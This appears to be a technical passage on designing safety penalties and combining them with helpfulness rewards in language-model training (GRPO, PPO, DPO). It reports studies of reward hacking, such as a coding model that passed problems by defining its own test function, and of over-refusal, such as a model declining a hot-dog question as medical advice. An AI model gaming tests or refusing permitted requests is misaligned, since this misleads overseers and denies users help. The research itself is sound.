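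Subtracting a fixed penalty from the rewards of unsafe replies still favours the more helpful ones. If two flagged replies have helpfulness rewards of 3 and 1, subtraction multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by 7.4 at β = 1. Replacing their rewards with a fixed value makes them equal, so the relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. The cap of −10 in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has the same effect as replacement, except on flagged replies with very low helpfulness rewards. Treating flagged replies equally is a reason to prefer replacement when the most helpful unsafe reply is also the most dangerous, provided the fixed value is well below the rewards of safe replies on every prompt.

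### Llama 2's threshold switch

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models of that name, describes a rule for choosing between a safety score and a helpfulness score. Meta trained a separate reward model for each, with scores between 0 and 1. Training used the safety score alone if the prompt was tagged as likely to draw an unsafe reply or if the safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score alone.

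The two conditions have very different effects. The table's row for the switch assumes that nobody tagged the car request. With a tag, the reward is a soft safety score with no helpfulness term to balance it, so the four replies score 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, and the flat refusal ranks first.

Meta chose 0.15 by testing the safety model on its own test set. At that threshold, 89% of the replies that the rule caught were unsafe (precision 0.89), but it missed 45% of the unsafe ones (recall 0.55). The misses matter only on untagged prompts, because every reply to a tagged prompt gets its safety score anyway. If the reference model is unsafe on 1% of replies to untagged prompts, and the reward advantage is 2 and β is 1 as in the earlier examples, helpfulness training without any safety rule would raise the unsafe share to 6.9%. Even an infinite penalty on the caught replies would leave it at 3.2%,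 because of the 45% miss rate.

Switching to the safety score for unsafe replies imposes a penalty that is finite and not always large. For example, an unsafe reply with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, so it ranks above a safe but useless reply that gets a reward of 0.05 from its helpfulness score.

Before training, Meta passed the chosen score through the logit function, which undoes the squashing into the range from 0 to 1, and then whitened the results, shifting and scaling them to a standard spread. According to the report, Meta did this to improve stability and to balance the reward with the KL term. Whitening keeps the reward scale at about 1 whatever the reward models produce, which makes the KL weight β easier to interpret. Meta set β to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. In the exact solution, a reward gap of one standard deviation between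 two responses would then change their relative odds by a factor of $e^{100}$ or more, so the KL term can't have been the main limit on how far the model moved from its starting point. The main limit was probably the training length of 200 to 400 iterations, with early stopping on held-out prompts.

Later schemes have kept only parts of the rule. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* still chooses the reward by type of prompt, and reports a better trade-off between safety and refusal than with one preference reward for all prompts. Qwen3Guard's rule still tests the response but doesn't use the tag. OpenAI's two published methods apply a safety signal and a helpfulness signal to the same reply.

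### Weighted sums and Rule Based Rewards

The simplest soft rule is a weighted sum of the helpfulness and safety scores. Subtracting a separately trained cost model's score, multiplied by a fixed weight, is the same rule with the sign reversed. Someone has to choose the weights, and plausible ones can rank replies badly. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives 1.5 points for a safe answer to a harmful prompt. For a merely sensitive prompt, it gives 0.5 for safety and 1.0 for complying. If the compliance point doesn't depend on safety, an unsafe answer to a sensitive prompt earns 1.0 and a safe refusal earns 0.5. The reward also has a factor that cancels the total when the model fakes a safety-rule lookup, but not when its answer is unsafe.

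The other problem is scale, since a weight of 5 has different effects on different prompts if the spread of the helpfulness reward varies between them. *AlphaAlign* (2025) standardises helpfulness within each group of sampled replies and rewards only the part above the group's average. Below-average safe replies get a helpfulness reward of zero instead of a negative one that might swamp the safety signal. The drawback is that training no longer distinguishes a mediocre safe reply from a terrible one.

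Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, fit the weights to data instead. Their method, from OpenAI, starts with a written policy that assigns each request one of three response types: a hard refusal, a soft refusal with some empathy (for self-harm, for instance), or full compliance. The policy breaks down into propositions, which are yes/no statements about a reply such as "contains a short apology", "judges the user" or "complies". A language model acting as grader reads the reply and gives the probability that each proposition is true. These probabilities, together with the probabilities of five summary classes from ideal to disallowed, are the features $\phi_i$. The total reward is

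$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ comes from a reward model trained on helpfulness alone.

To fit the weights, the team used about 6,700 safety-related prompts and generated four replies to each. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones (preachy or illogical, for example) and one reply containing the forbidden content. The policy says which reply should beat which. For every such pair, with $c_a$ the better reply, the loss is

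$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(c_a)\right),$$

which falls to zero once the better reply leads by a full point. Since there are only about 20 features per response type, the fit takes minutes on a laptop, and around 300 prompts per category were enough.

The car example shows how large the safety term becomes. Suppose the only proposition is that the reply contains disallowed instructions, and the grader is certain this is true of full compliance and false of the refusal. Full compliance has 4 more points of helpfulness, so the loss reaches zero when the weight reaches −5. If the grader gave full compliance a probability of 0.9, the weight would have to be −5.6. The method is formally a soft sum, but with a confident grader it behaves like a hard penalty whose size is set by the data. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes a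 similar aim of enforcing the safety preferences while changing the total reward no more than necessary. It also says that OpenAI had used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

A one-point margin is enough to rank responses in the right order, but it doesn't guarantee a particular share of unsafe responses. At β = 1, a one-point lead changes the odds by a factor of only 2.7. A developer with a target rate of unsafe responses would have to widen the margin by the logarithmic terms in the formula for C.

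The experiments compared three versions of a model roughly the size of GPT-4. The first learned from helpfulness data only, the second from that data plus human safety labels, and the third from that data plus the rules. Researchers on the team judged the replies without knowing which model had written them. A grader using the same propositions also checked replies to unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

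| Training | No disallowed content, human judges | Safe requests answered, human judges | No disallowed content, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Rules gave the best balance between safety and avoiding unnecessary refusals, but human labels gave the safest model. Mu and colleagues summarise the human judgements with a score that weights the two goals equally (97.1 for rules, 91.7 for human labels), but a developer who cares more about the last few unsafe replies might prefer the human-label model. That baseline had to be fixed before it was usable, because its first version refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the labelled safe prompts had included a refusal ranked as bad.

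The appendix has something closer to a sweep of the penalty's size, on a smaller model. The team set the class weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal reply down to −1 for disallowed content, and then multiplied them by ten. The increase raised the share of replies free of disallowed content from 96.2% to 98.6%, removing more than half of the remaining violations, but lowered the share of safe requests answered from 90.3% to 87.7%. With the fitted weights, these shares were 94.5% and 93.7%. (Two column headings in the appendix table seem to be swapped, so these figures follow the paper's text.) Even the small hand-set weights produced more refusals of safe requests than the fitted ones, which suggests that the pattern of the weights mattered as well as their size.

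In a further test relevant to Llama 2's tagged branch, over-refusal rose slightly when the team dropped the helpfulness reward model on safety-related prompts and trained on the rules alone.

### Safe-completions and the value of zero

The 2024 policy required a hard refusal when a user asked for help with a crime, so safe partial help with the car would probably have counted as a fault. OpenAI changed this with GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues use a product as the reward, and a reply can earn a high helpfulness score in that product either by doing what the user asked or by serving the user indirectly with safe alternatives and a well-reasoned refusal.

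When the reward is the product of the safety and helpfulness scores, a severe violation with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, the lowest possible. A safe reply with no helpfulness also gets 0, so the product penalizes the worst violation no more than a useless answer.

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with a severe violation 90% of the time and a curt refusal the other 10%, and that the violation earns 0 and the refusal 0.2. In the exact solution, the share of violations is 88% at β = 1 and 55% at β = 0.1, and it falls to 0.04% only when β is about 0.02. If the refusal offered something useful and earned 0.5, the share at β = 0.1 would be 5.7%. The indirect helpfulness score therefore helps make the scheme safe, because it creates most of the gap between a good refusal and a violation. A developer who copies the multiplication but uses an ordinary helpfulness reward model,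 which tends to rate refusals near the bottom, loses that gap.

The published evaluation compares safe-completions with refusal training in two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had a setup similar to OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways. The evaluation used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four replies to each prompt, and a reasoning model graded the replies.

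In the controlled pair, safe-completions made replies to dual-use prompts safer. Safety was about the same on benign and malicious prompts, except for a small drop on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Graders scored helpfulness only for safe replies, and on malicious prompts it rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. Its unsafe replies were also less harmful. Among unsafe replies to prompts about biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

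Human reviewers, working without OpenAI's policy, judged replies to 2,000 of the prompts. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained reply more helpful in 30%.

This is the best evidence from a commercial developer that judging the reply works better than judging the request. It provides little evidence about the effect of multiplying the two scores, because the two controlled models differed in their supervised examples as well as their reward, and neither combined the same scores by subtracting a penalty or taking a weighted sum.

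Some schemes combine a soft reward with a hard rule. *SafeCtrl-RL* raises quality and safety to powers that set their balance, then multiplies them. If the safety score is below a threshold such as 0.8, a hard rule sets the reward to zero for harm in critical categories. The leaky reply, with a safety score of 0.6, would get zero if its harm belonged to one of these categories, but it would then only tie with a useless reply, as in OpenAI's multiplied reward.

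*SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a method for models that read images, gates the reward on format instead, so badly structured output earns zero. Otherwise, half the reward depends on labelling the request's safety correctly and half on then responding correctly, which for an unsafe request means refusing. The code recognises refusals by keywords such as "sorry", so on the car request, partial help without such a word would earn no more for behaviour than full instructions. On a model with 4 billion parameters, the score on one jailbreak test rose from 88.1 to 99.6, and refusals on a test of oversensitivity fell from 27.0% to 24.3%. Those are good results for a rule that doesn't distinguish partial help from a violation, but the tests don't reward partial help either.

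### Concave transformations

In a weighted sum, a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on the other. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. One reply beats a reference reply 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% of the time on harmlessness. Another beats it 45% of the time on one measure and 99% of the time on the other. Most people would prefer the first, but the Bradley-Terry scores add up to 4.4 for both, so training on the sum favors neither.

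Their remedy is to subtract the reference reply's score and take the logarithm of the sigmoid before adding:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\right).$$

The sigmoid is the probability that the reply beats the reference on measure $i$. If the two judgements are independent for a given reply, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that it beats the reference on both. The even reply now scores −0.21 and the lopsided one −0.81, so at β = 1 training raises the even reply's probability relative to the lopsided one's by a factor of 1.8. Subtracting the reference also removes any offset that the reward model attaches to a prompt. The reference for harmlessness was a canned refusal, and the reference for helpfulness was an estimate of the 85th percentile among the starting model's replies.

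Undoing the logarithm gives a product of two numbers between 0 and 1, which is the form of OpenAI's reward. The two rewards behave differently near zero. If the safety score of full compliance in the car example fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the refusal's lead would grow from 0.11 to 0.20 under the plain product, but from 0.8 to 5.4 with the logarithm. The logarithm therefore gives a large penalty for a confident judgement that a response is unsafe and a mild one for an uncertain judgement.

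Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 at several KL strengths. At every strength, a separate evaluator judged the model trained on the transformed sum to be both more helpful and more harmless than the one trained on the raw sum. The raw sum usually lost on one of the two measures, and its results got worse as the model moved further from its starting point.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, reach a similar shape from economics. They list two faults in linear sums. Several mildly good scores can hide one terrible score, and a gain on a measure that is already satisfactory counts as much as a gain on one that is dangerously low. Economists describe a person's benefit from bread with a curve that is very steep near starvation and flattens as bread becomes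 plentiful (the Inada conditions). The transformation applies the same idea above and below a threshold τ:

$$\text{IRT}(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & r > \tau \\[2mm] b\,(r-\tau) & r \le \tau. \end{cases}$$

γ sets how fast the curve flattens (at γ = 1 the upper branch is the logarithm), and $b$ sets the slope below the threshold. The best settings in their search, which give the φ in the earlier table, were γ = 1, $b$ = 2 and τ = 0, applied only to the harmlessness reward. The slope below the threshold is then 2, so a bad score lowers the total twice as much as in a plain sum, whereas economists' curves become infinitely steep near zero.

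It may matter more that the transformation flattens high safety scores than that it steepens low ones. In the car example, a plain sum with a weight of 30 put the flat refusal first. With the transformation and the same weight, the four replies receive rewards of −21.0, 3.4, 4.1 and 1.8, and partial help still leads. No weight could put the refusal first, since its advantage in the safety term never exceeds 0.22. A developer can therefore raise the weight until full compliance is far below everything else, almost as under a hard penalty, without teaching the model to refuse. But the threshold has to be in the right place. At a weight of 5, the transformation cuts partial help's lead over the leaky reply from 1.0 to 0.2 because both are above the threshold.

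Experiments give some support to transforming the rewards before adding them. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and a larger Gemma model judged the replies. The model trained on transformed rewards won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons that had a winner, though 55% of comparisons ended in ties. On helpfulness it won 52%. The model trained on the plain sum showed the second fault of linear sums, since it had learned to collect harmlessness reward where there was no harm to avoid. When asked about hot-dog toppings, it replied that it was not a doctor and could not give medical advice. Flattening the harmlessness reward leaves less to gain from such replies.

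The ablations are harder to explain. Removing only the steeper slope cut helpfulness wins to 7%. The paper attributes this to replies that dodged the question, but a weaker penalty ought to cause less dodging. With only the logarithm removed, the model won 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness, so most of the gain came without the logarithm. The paper reports some sensitivity to the settings. Its baseline was an equal-weight sum, and a plain sum with a well-chosen weight might have closed part of the gap.

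## What the training algorithm does to a large penalty

In the exact solution, a hard penalty of any size leaves the ranking of unflagged replies unchanged. Real training only approximates that solution from a limited sample of replies, and the training code usually clips, centres or rescales their rewards before they affect the model. These steps work well for rewards of ordinary size, but when one reply scores −100 and the others score between 1 and 3, they can shrink the differences among the unflagged replies almost to nothing.

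### One flagged reply in a GRPO group

Suppose the model writes four replies to a prompt under GRPO. Three are safe, with helpfulness rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the classifier flags the fourth. The table gives the advantages after GRPO's centring and division, for four possible values of the flagged reply's reward after the penalty. In the table, "clean" means unflagged.

| Reward of flagged reply | Clean reply, 1 | Clean reply, 2 | Clean reply, 3 | Flagged reply | Gap between best and worst clean reply |
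|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 | −1.34 | 1.79 |
| −5 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.88 | −1.69 | 0.64 |
| −10 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.76 | −1.72 | 0.38 |
| −100 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | −1.73 | 0.05 |

Lowering the flagged reply's reward from 0 to −100 makes the push against it only 29% stronger, but it cuts the gap between the best and worst clean replies to a fortieth of its former size. The clean replies stay in the same order, but nearly all the information about how much better one is than another is lost, so training encourages the dullest almost as strongly as the best. This effect, called reward distortion, starts well before −100. At −10, the gap is already down to about a fifth of its original size.

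The flagged reply's advantage has a floor because of how normalisation works. Normalised advantages sum to zero, and their squares sum to the number of replies, $n$. If the flagged reply has an advantage of $-a$, the other $n-1$ advantages must add up to $a$, so their squares sum to at least $a^2/(n-1)$. Then

$$a^2 + \frac{a^2}{n-1} \le n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a \le \sqrt{n-1}.$$

The floor is −1.73 for four replies and −3.87 for sixteen. It is slightly higher in code that computes the standard deviation with $n-1$ in the denominator. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a floor of $-(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ for that version, which is −1.5 for four replies.

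The floor also limits how much a penalty can reduce flagged replies against the KL term. However large C is, the normalised gap between one flagged reply and the clean ones cannot exceed about $n/\sqrt{n-1}$ in a group of n replies, or 2.3 in a group of four. As a rough guide, a gap of 2.3 divides the odds of a flagged reply by 10 at β = 1, whereas the exact solution for C = 100 would practically eliminate such replies. A smaller β or a larger group allows a larger reduction.

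Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, measured the loss of contrast on real reward-model scores. They took 5,000 saved groups of 16 replies, shifted one reward in each group and recalculated the advantages. A shift of 4.7 points shrank the differences among the other fifteen advantages to 14.5% of their original size, and a shift of 18.6 points shrank them to 3.6%. The spread of scores within a group is what matters here, and it was typically 0.165 points, so the smaller shift was 28 times as large. The spread across all prompts was about 1.2 points.

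They also tried replacing the mean with an average that resists outliers, but this preserved no more of the contrast because the damage comes from dividing by the spread. Capping each reward's distance from the centre before computing the spread preserved about half. The calculation used stored replies and involved no training, so it measures the signal a model would receive, not what the model would learn from it.

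### Groups with several flags, or nothing else

With a very large penalty, the advantages depend only on the fraction $f$ of the group that the classifier flags. Flagged replies get $-\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ and clean ones get $\sqrt{f/(1-f)}$. In a group of four, one flag gives −1.73 for the flagged reply and 0.58 for each clean one, two flags give −1 and 1, and three give −0.58 and 1.73. The only safe reply in a group is therefore strongly reinforced, which is useful on prompts where the model usually complies.

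If the classifier flags all four replies, the group carries no information about safety. A subtracted constant cancels, as in the exact solution, so replies with helpfulness rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 get advantages from −1.34 to 1.34. Training then reinforces the most helpful reply as strongly as if none had been flagged. If flagged replies instead get a fixed low reward, all four rewards are identical and the group gives no training signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes the same loss of signal in groups where every answer is correct.

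Even the fixed reward for flagged replies is safe only if no other part of the reward varies. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that when every attempt in a group fails its task, the division cancels the coefficient on a small auxiliary reward, so that reward produces full-size advantages. In a group where every reply is flagged, a tiny bonus for tidy formatting would likewise become the whole signal, and training would teach the model to write tidier unsafe replies.

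Groups in which every reply is unsafe become more common as the model's share of unsafe replies rises. If 20% of replies to a prompt are unsafe, a group of four is entirely unsafe 0.16% of the time. If 90% are unsafe, this happens 66% of the time with a group of four and 19% of the time with a group of sixteen.

The coding experiments of Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the exact size of a penalty matters little after normalisation. Their 4-billion-parameter model could pass programming problems by defining its own test function. A passing solution earned 3.5 and a failing one 0.5. A stronger check examined a third of the passing solutions, starting with the groups that had the fewest passes, and gave any cheat it caught a reward of −2.5. Cheating nearly disappeared within about ten training steps in all three runs. It was also suppressed in a single run where caught cheats received −0.25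 instead.

A larger penalty did not make up for weaker detection. When the check examined only a tenth of the passing solutions, a reward of −11.5 cut cheating to about 2% of replies for a while, but the rate was back at 10% by the end of the 40-step run and reached 45% within ten steps of a continuation. The level of the fixed reward did matter in one respect. In three runs that checked every passing solution but gave a cheat the same 0.5 as an honest failure, cheating still made up between 1% and 21% of late replies, while a reward of −2.5 removed it. In a group containing only cheats and failures, equal rewards leave nothing to learn from. By analogy, the reward for an unsafe reply should sit clearly below the reward for a useless safe one. (These results concern cheating in code, and several come from one run each.)

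### Clipping, whitening and the value function

PPO's training code may alter the reward several times before it computes advantages. Reward clipping, for example, limits every reward to a set range. Suppose the range is −10 to 10 and the penalty C is 100. If the code subtracts the penalty and then clips, every flagged reply ends at −10, so for ordinary rewards, penalties of 20 and 100 have the same effect. In a normalised group like the one above, this would help, since the clean gap would be 0.38 instead of 0.05. If the code clips the reward model's score and then subtracts the penalty, the full penalty of 100 remains. Both the range and the order vary between implementations, so it is worth printing the reward of a flagged reply just before the code computes advantages.

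Clipping the advantage after normalisation may have no effect. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) trained a small model to write social media posts and limited normalised advantages to between −3 and 3. It used groups of eight, in which no advantage can fall below −2.65, so the limit could never be reached.

Many implementations also rescale rewards or advantages across a whole batch. Suppose helpfulness rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the classifier flags a fraction $p$ of replies, regardless of how helpful they are. After the penalty, the batch has a standard deviation of

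$$\sqrt{1 + C^2\,p\,(1-p)}.$$

The table shows, for the case where 1% of replies are flagged, the size of a one-point helpfulness gap and of the penalty after the code divides both by this figure.

| Penalty C | Standard deviation of the batch | One point of helpfulness becomes | The penalty becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 99.5 | 0.01 | 10.05 |

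When rewards are divided by their standard deviation, raising C from 100 to 1,000 adds almost nothing to the penalty and removes nine tenths of the remaining helpfulness signal. Dividing rewards by 10 has the same effect as multiplying β by 10, so a developer who raises C also unintentionally holds the model closer to its starting point. The rescaled penalty also changes during training. If unsafe replies fall to 1 in 10,000, the standard deviation at C = 100 drops from 10 to 1.4, and the rescaled penalty rises from 10 to 71.

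Rescaling rewards across the whole batch lets a flagged reply to one prompt shrink the reward differences among clean replies to every other prompt in the batch. GRPO's division does not have this effect across prompts because it rescales the rewards for each prompt separately.

The value function has a separate problem because it learns by minimising squared error. Suppose one of 100 replies is flagged, C = 100, and the value function cannot predict which reply will be unsafe. Its best prediction is then the average, and the flagged reply accounts for about 98% of the total squared error, compared with about half when C = 10. At C = 100, the value function therefore learns mostly about the penalty, although it must also evaluate the other 99 replies.

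The value model's errors grow with the penalty C. If it overestimates the chance of an unsafe reply to a chemistry question by two percentage points, its reward prediction is 2 points too low at C = 100. Every harmless reply to that question then gets an undeserved advantage of 2, which is twice the whole spread of helpfulness. At C = 10, the same error adds an advantage of 0.2.

PPO's limit on probability ratios caps the effect of a penalty within each round of updates, so a larger penalty mostly makes the tokens in a flagged reply reach that limit sooner.

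### Dropping the division, or normalising each reward separately

One response to these problems is to subtract the group mean and skip the division, but published results disagree about whether this helps. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports ablations in which skipping the division improved both quality and diversity when the reward came from a preference model, whose scores are dense and noisy, but made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics. *AlphaBet* (2026) compares event-forecasting models trained with and without the division, under two scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. The models trained with the division became overconfident but picked the right outcome about as often. The division seems to have kept the order of the outcomes and distorted the stated probabilities. A soft safety score is useful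 because of the size of its grades, so the division probably harms it more than it harms a yes/no flag.

However, in NVIDIA's *GDPO* paper, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two rewards, one for calling the right software tools and one for using the right format. Without the division, none of the model's test outputs had the correct format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO.

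A very large penalty causes problems even without the division. In the group of four with a flagged reward of −100, subtracting the mean gives the clean replies 24.5, 25.5 and 26.5 and the flagged reply −76.5. The gap between the best and worst clean replies is 2 again, but the worst still gets 92% of the push that the best gets. If the optimiser then shrinks oversized updates to a maximum length, as many do, it also shrinks the contribution of every other prompt in the batch.

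Adding the rewards before normalising causes a related problem. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that the component with the highest variance can dominate the result, whatever weights the developer intended. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis and de Schaetzen, 2026) notes that all the components share one denominator, so changing the weight on one constraint also changes the relative weight of every other component. A hard penalty is an extreme case because it has by far the largest variance in any group where it appears.

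Liu and colleagues therefore normalise each reward within the group first and add the results, with weights if desired:

$$A_j = w_1\,\frac{r_{1,j}-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} + w_2\,\frac{r_{2,j}-\mu_2}{\sigma_2}.$$

They then normalise these sums across the batch so that the updates do not grow with the number of rewards. Suppose the flagged reply in the running example has a helpfulness reward of 4. The normalised helpfulness rewards for the four replies are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and the normalised flag is 0.58 for each clean reply and −1.73 for the flagged one. The flag's values are the same for C = 1 and C = 1,000 because dividing by the flag's own standard deviation cancels the constant, so only the weight on the flag changes its effect. With equal weights, the flagged reply's total is −0.39, which is above the worst clean reply's −0.76. The weight on the flag has to exceed about 1.2 to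 put the flagged reply last. At a weight of 2, the totals are −0.19, 0.71, 1.60 and −2.12, and the gap between the best and worst clean replies is still 1.79 before the batch step.

Separate normalisation suits a flag better than a soft score. In a group without unsafe replies, the flag is constant and contributes nothing, but a soft score still varies a little, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that variation. Suppose a group has two replies offering safe partial help with the car request (safety 0.9, helpfulness 1.5) and two flat refusals (safety 1.0, helpfulness −1.0). After separate normalisation, partial help scores 1 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, and refusal scores the reverse. With equal weights, every reply totals zero, so a difference of 0.1 in safety counts as much as a difference of 2.5 in helpfulness. If safety has any higher weight, training favours refusal.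 In a plain sum with a safety weight of 1, partial help would score 2.4 higher than refusal.

A bounded soft score can instead go straight into the sum, since it cannot produce an outlier. In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) averaged scores between 0 and 1 for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and trained with ordinary GRPO in groups of four. On a half-billion-parameter model, the safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.70, and the other three also rose. The same reward model was used for training and final scoring, and no run used a hard penalty, so the result shows that the method trains stably but not that it is better than a hard penalty.

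The evidence for GDPO comes from tool use, mathematics and code, and none of it involves a safety reward. Averaged over five runs, GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.2% to 40.9% on a model twice as large. In mathematics, where the second reward was for staying under a length limit, GDPO beat GRPO on all five tests with the smallest model, but with the two larger models GRPO matched or slightly beat it on several tests.

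Those mathematics runs also showed that weights set priorities poorly when one reward is much easier to earn. The models learned to be brief within about 100 steps, while their accuracy dipped. Halving the weight on brevity barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers had a clearer effect. Accuracy under GDPO on AIME, a set of competition problems, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Refusing is probably the easy way to earn a safety reward, so the same imbalance could arise in safety training. The corresponding design for safety counts helpfulness only for unflagged replies, as a fixed low reward for flagged replies does.

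### Unsafe replies that rarely appear in training

A penalty affects training only when the model produces an unsafe reply and the classifier flags it. If one in 10,000 replies is unsafe, a batch of 1,000 has only a 9.5% chance of containing an unsafe reply ($1 - 0.9999^{1000}$). Over 400 batches, the model would produce about 40 unsafe replies.

Suppose, for illustration, that each flagged reply cuts the model's unsafe rate by 5% of its current value. Halving the rate then takes about 14 flagged replies. Two batches supply that many when the unsafe rate is 1%, but it takes at least 140 batches at 1 in 10,000 and at least 1,400 at 1 in 100,000. Because flagged replies become rarer as the unsafe rate falls, suppression slows down, and a run of ordinary length stops far above the rate that the exact solution predicts for a large C.

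Raising C does not produce more unsafe replies to learn from. Without normalisation, a larger C makes the occasional update larger, which adds noise, and limits on update size cancel part of the increase. With GRPO's normalisation, the update for each flagged reply hardly grows. Supplying more unsafe examples is more useful. If a tenth of the prompts in each batch draw unsafe replies 5% of the time, a batch of 1,000 averages about five unsafe replies. Training on stored pairs of safe and unsafe replies also avoids the problem, since it does not depend on what the model happens to generate.

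### Several penalties at once

Krishnan and Evans give an informal account of training a model whose penalties could add up to more than its reward. The half-billion-parameter model earned between 0.1 and 0.8 for posts that resembled successful ones, and lost between 0.1 and 0.3 for each of several faults, such as echoing the prompt, repeating phrases or writing nothing. They say the model learned that any creative attempt risked several deductions and began copying familiar text, eventually reproducing its own system prompt. They cut the penalties by 60–75% and recommend that total penalties never exceed half of a typical positive reward.

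Their evidence is weak because they also changed other parts of the system, including the wording of the prompts, and ran no controlled comparison. Their figures also conflict, since they report −0.85 as both the original maximum total and the reduced one. A maximum of −0.85 would also break their own rule, since half of 0.8 is 0.4.

The rule of thumb would also be wrong for a safety flag, whose penalty has to outweigh the whole helpfulness advantage of an unsafe reply. Repetition and similarity checks can catch almost any post a small model writes, including acceptable ones, so avoiding them means avoiding the task. A safety penalty, by contrast, falls mostly on replies the developer wants to remove, as long as the classifier rarely flags safe ones. If it often flags safe replies, the account's warning applies to safety penalties too.

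### Setting C so that training can use it

Penalties are easiest to compare across projects when developers state them as multiples of the standard deviation of helpfulness rewards among replies to the same prompt. A penalty of 10 is 5 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 2, and about 60 for the reward model that Li, Tian and colleagues studied. For that model, the standard deviation across the whole dataset would be misleading because it is seven times as large as the one among replies to the same prompt.

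In GRPO code that adds the rewards and then normalises, the clean gaps shrink by a predictable amount. If one reply in a group of $n$ is flagged and lies $D$ spreads below the average of the clean replies, the share of the clean gaps that remains is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n} + \frac{(n-1)\,D^2}{n^2}}},$$

compared with normalising the clean replies on their own.

| Distance D, in spreads | 4 replies | 8 replies | 16 replies |
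|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 73% | 83% |
| 10 | 23% | 29% | 38% |
| 30 | 8% | 10% | 14% |
| 100 | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The earlier example needed a penalty of 7.5 against a reward advantage of 2. If the spread is 1, a flagged reply falls 5.5 spreads below the clean ones, and the gaps between clean replies keep 61% of their size in groups of sixteen and 39% in groups of four. Larger groups therefore partly remedy the problem where there is enough compute.

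Normalising helpfulness before adding the penalty avoids most of the loss. In the running example with the flagged reply at a helpfulness of 4, dividing helpfulness by its standard deviation, subtracting a penalty of 5 and then only removing the mean gives the clean replies −0.09, 0.80 and 1.70 and the flagged reply −2.41. The gap between the best and worst clean replies stays at 1.79. Dividing by a running average of the within-prompt spread is better than dividing by each group's own spread, which would amplify the noise in a group of nearly equal replies to full size. C should still be moderate, since at 100 the shared push on all clean replies would again be much larger than the differences between them.

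Developers can check for distortion during a run by logging the differences in advantage among clean replies, separately for groups with and without a flagged reply. If the differences are much smaller in groups with a flagged reply, the penalty is weakening the helpfulness signal. Li, Tian and colleagues use the root mean square of all pairwise differences, which requires only the saved rewards and advantages. Developers can also easily record the number of flagged replies in each batch, which shows whether the penalty is being applied at all, and the share of groups in which the classifier flags every reply, which shows how often the penalty cannot distinguish between replies.

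## Hard penalties in direct preference training

Direct preference optimisation does not compute a reward, so there is no reward to subtract a penalty from. SafeDPO (Kim et al.) therefore applies the penalty by relabelling pairs in the data and including a safety margin Δ in the loss.

### From an infinite penalty to relabelled pairs

The derivation starts from the most severe hard penalty possible. A safe reply keeps its helpfulness reward, and an unsafe one gets minus infinity:

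$$r_c(x,y)=\begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } y \text{ is safe,}\\ -\infty & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe.}\end{cases}$$

In the exact solution, the factor $e^{r_c/\beta}$ is then zero for every unsafe reply, so the ideal model never produces one.

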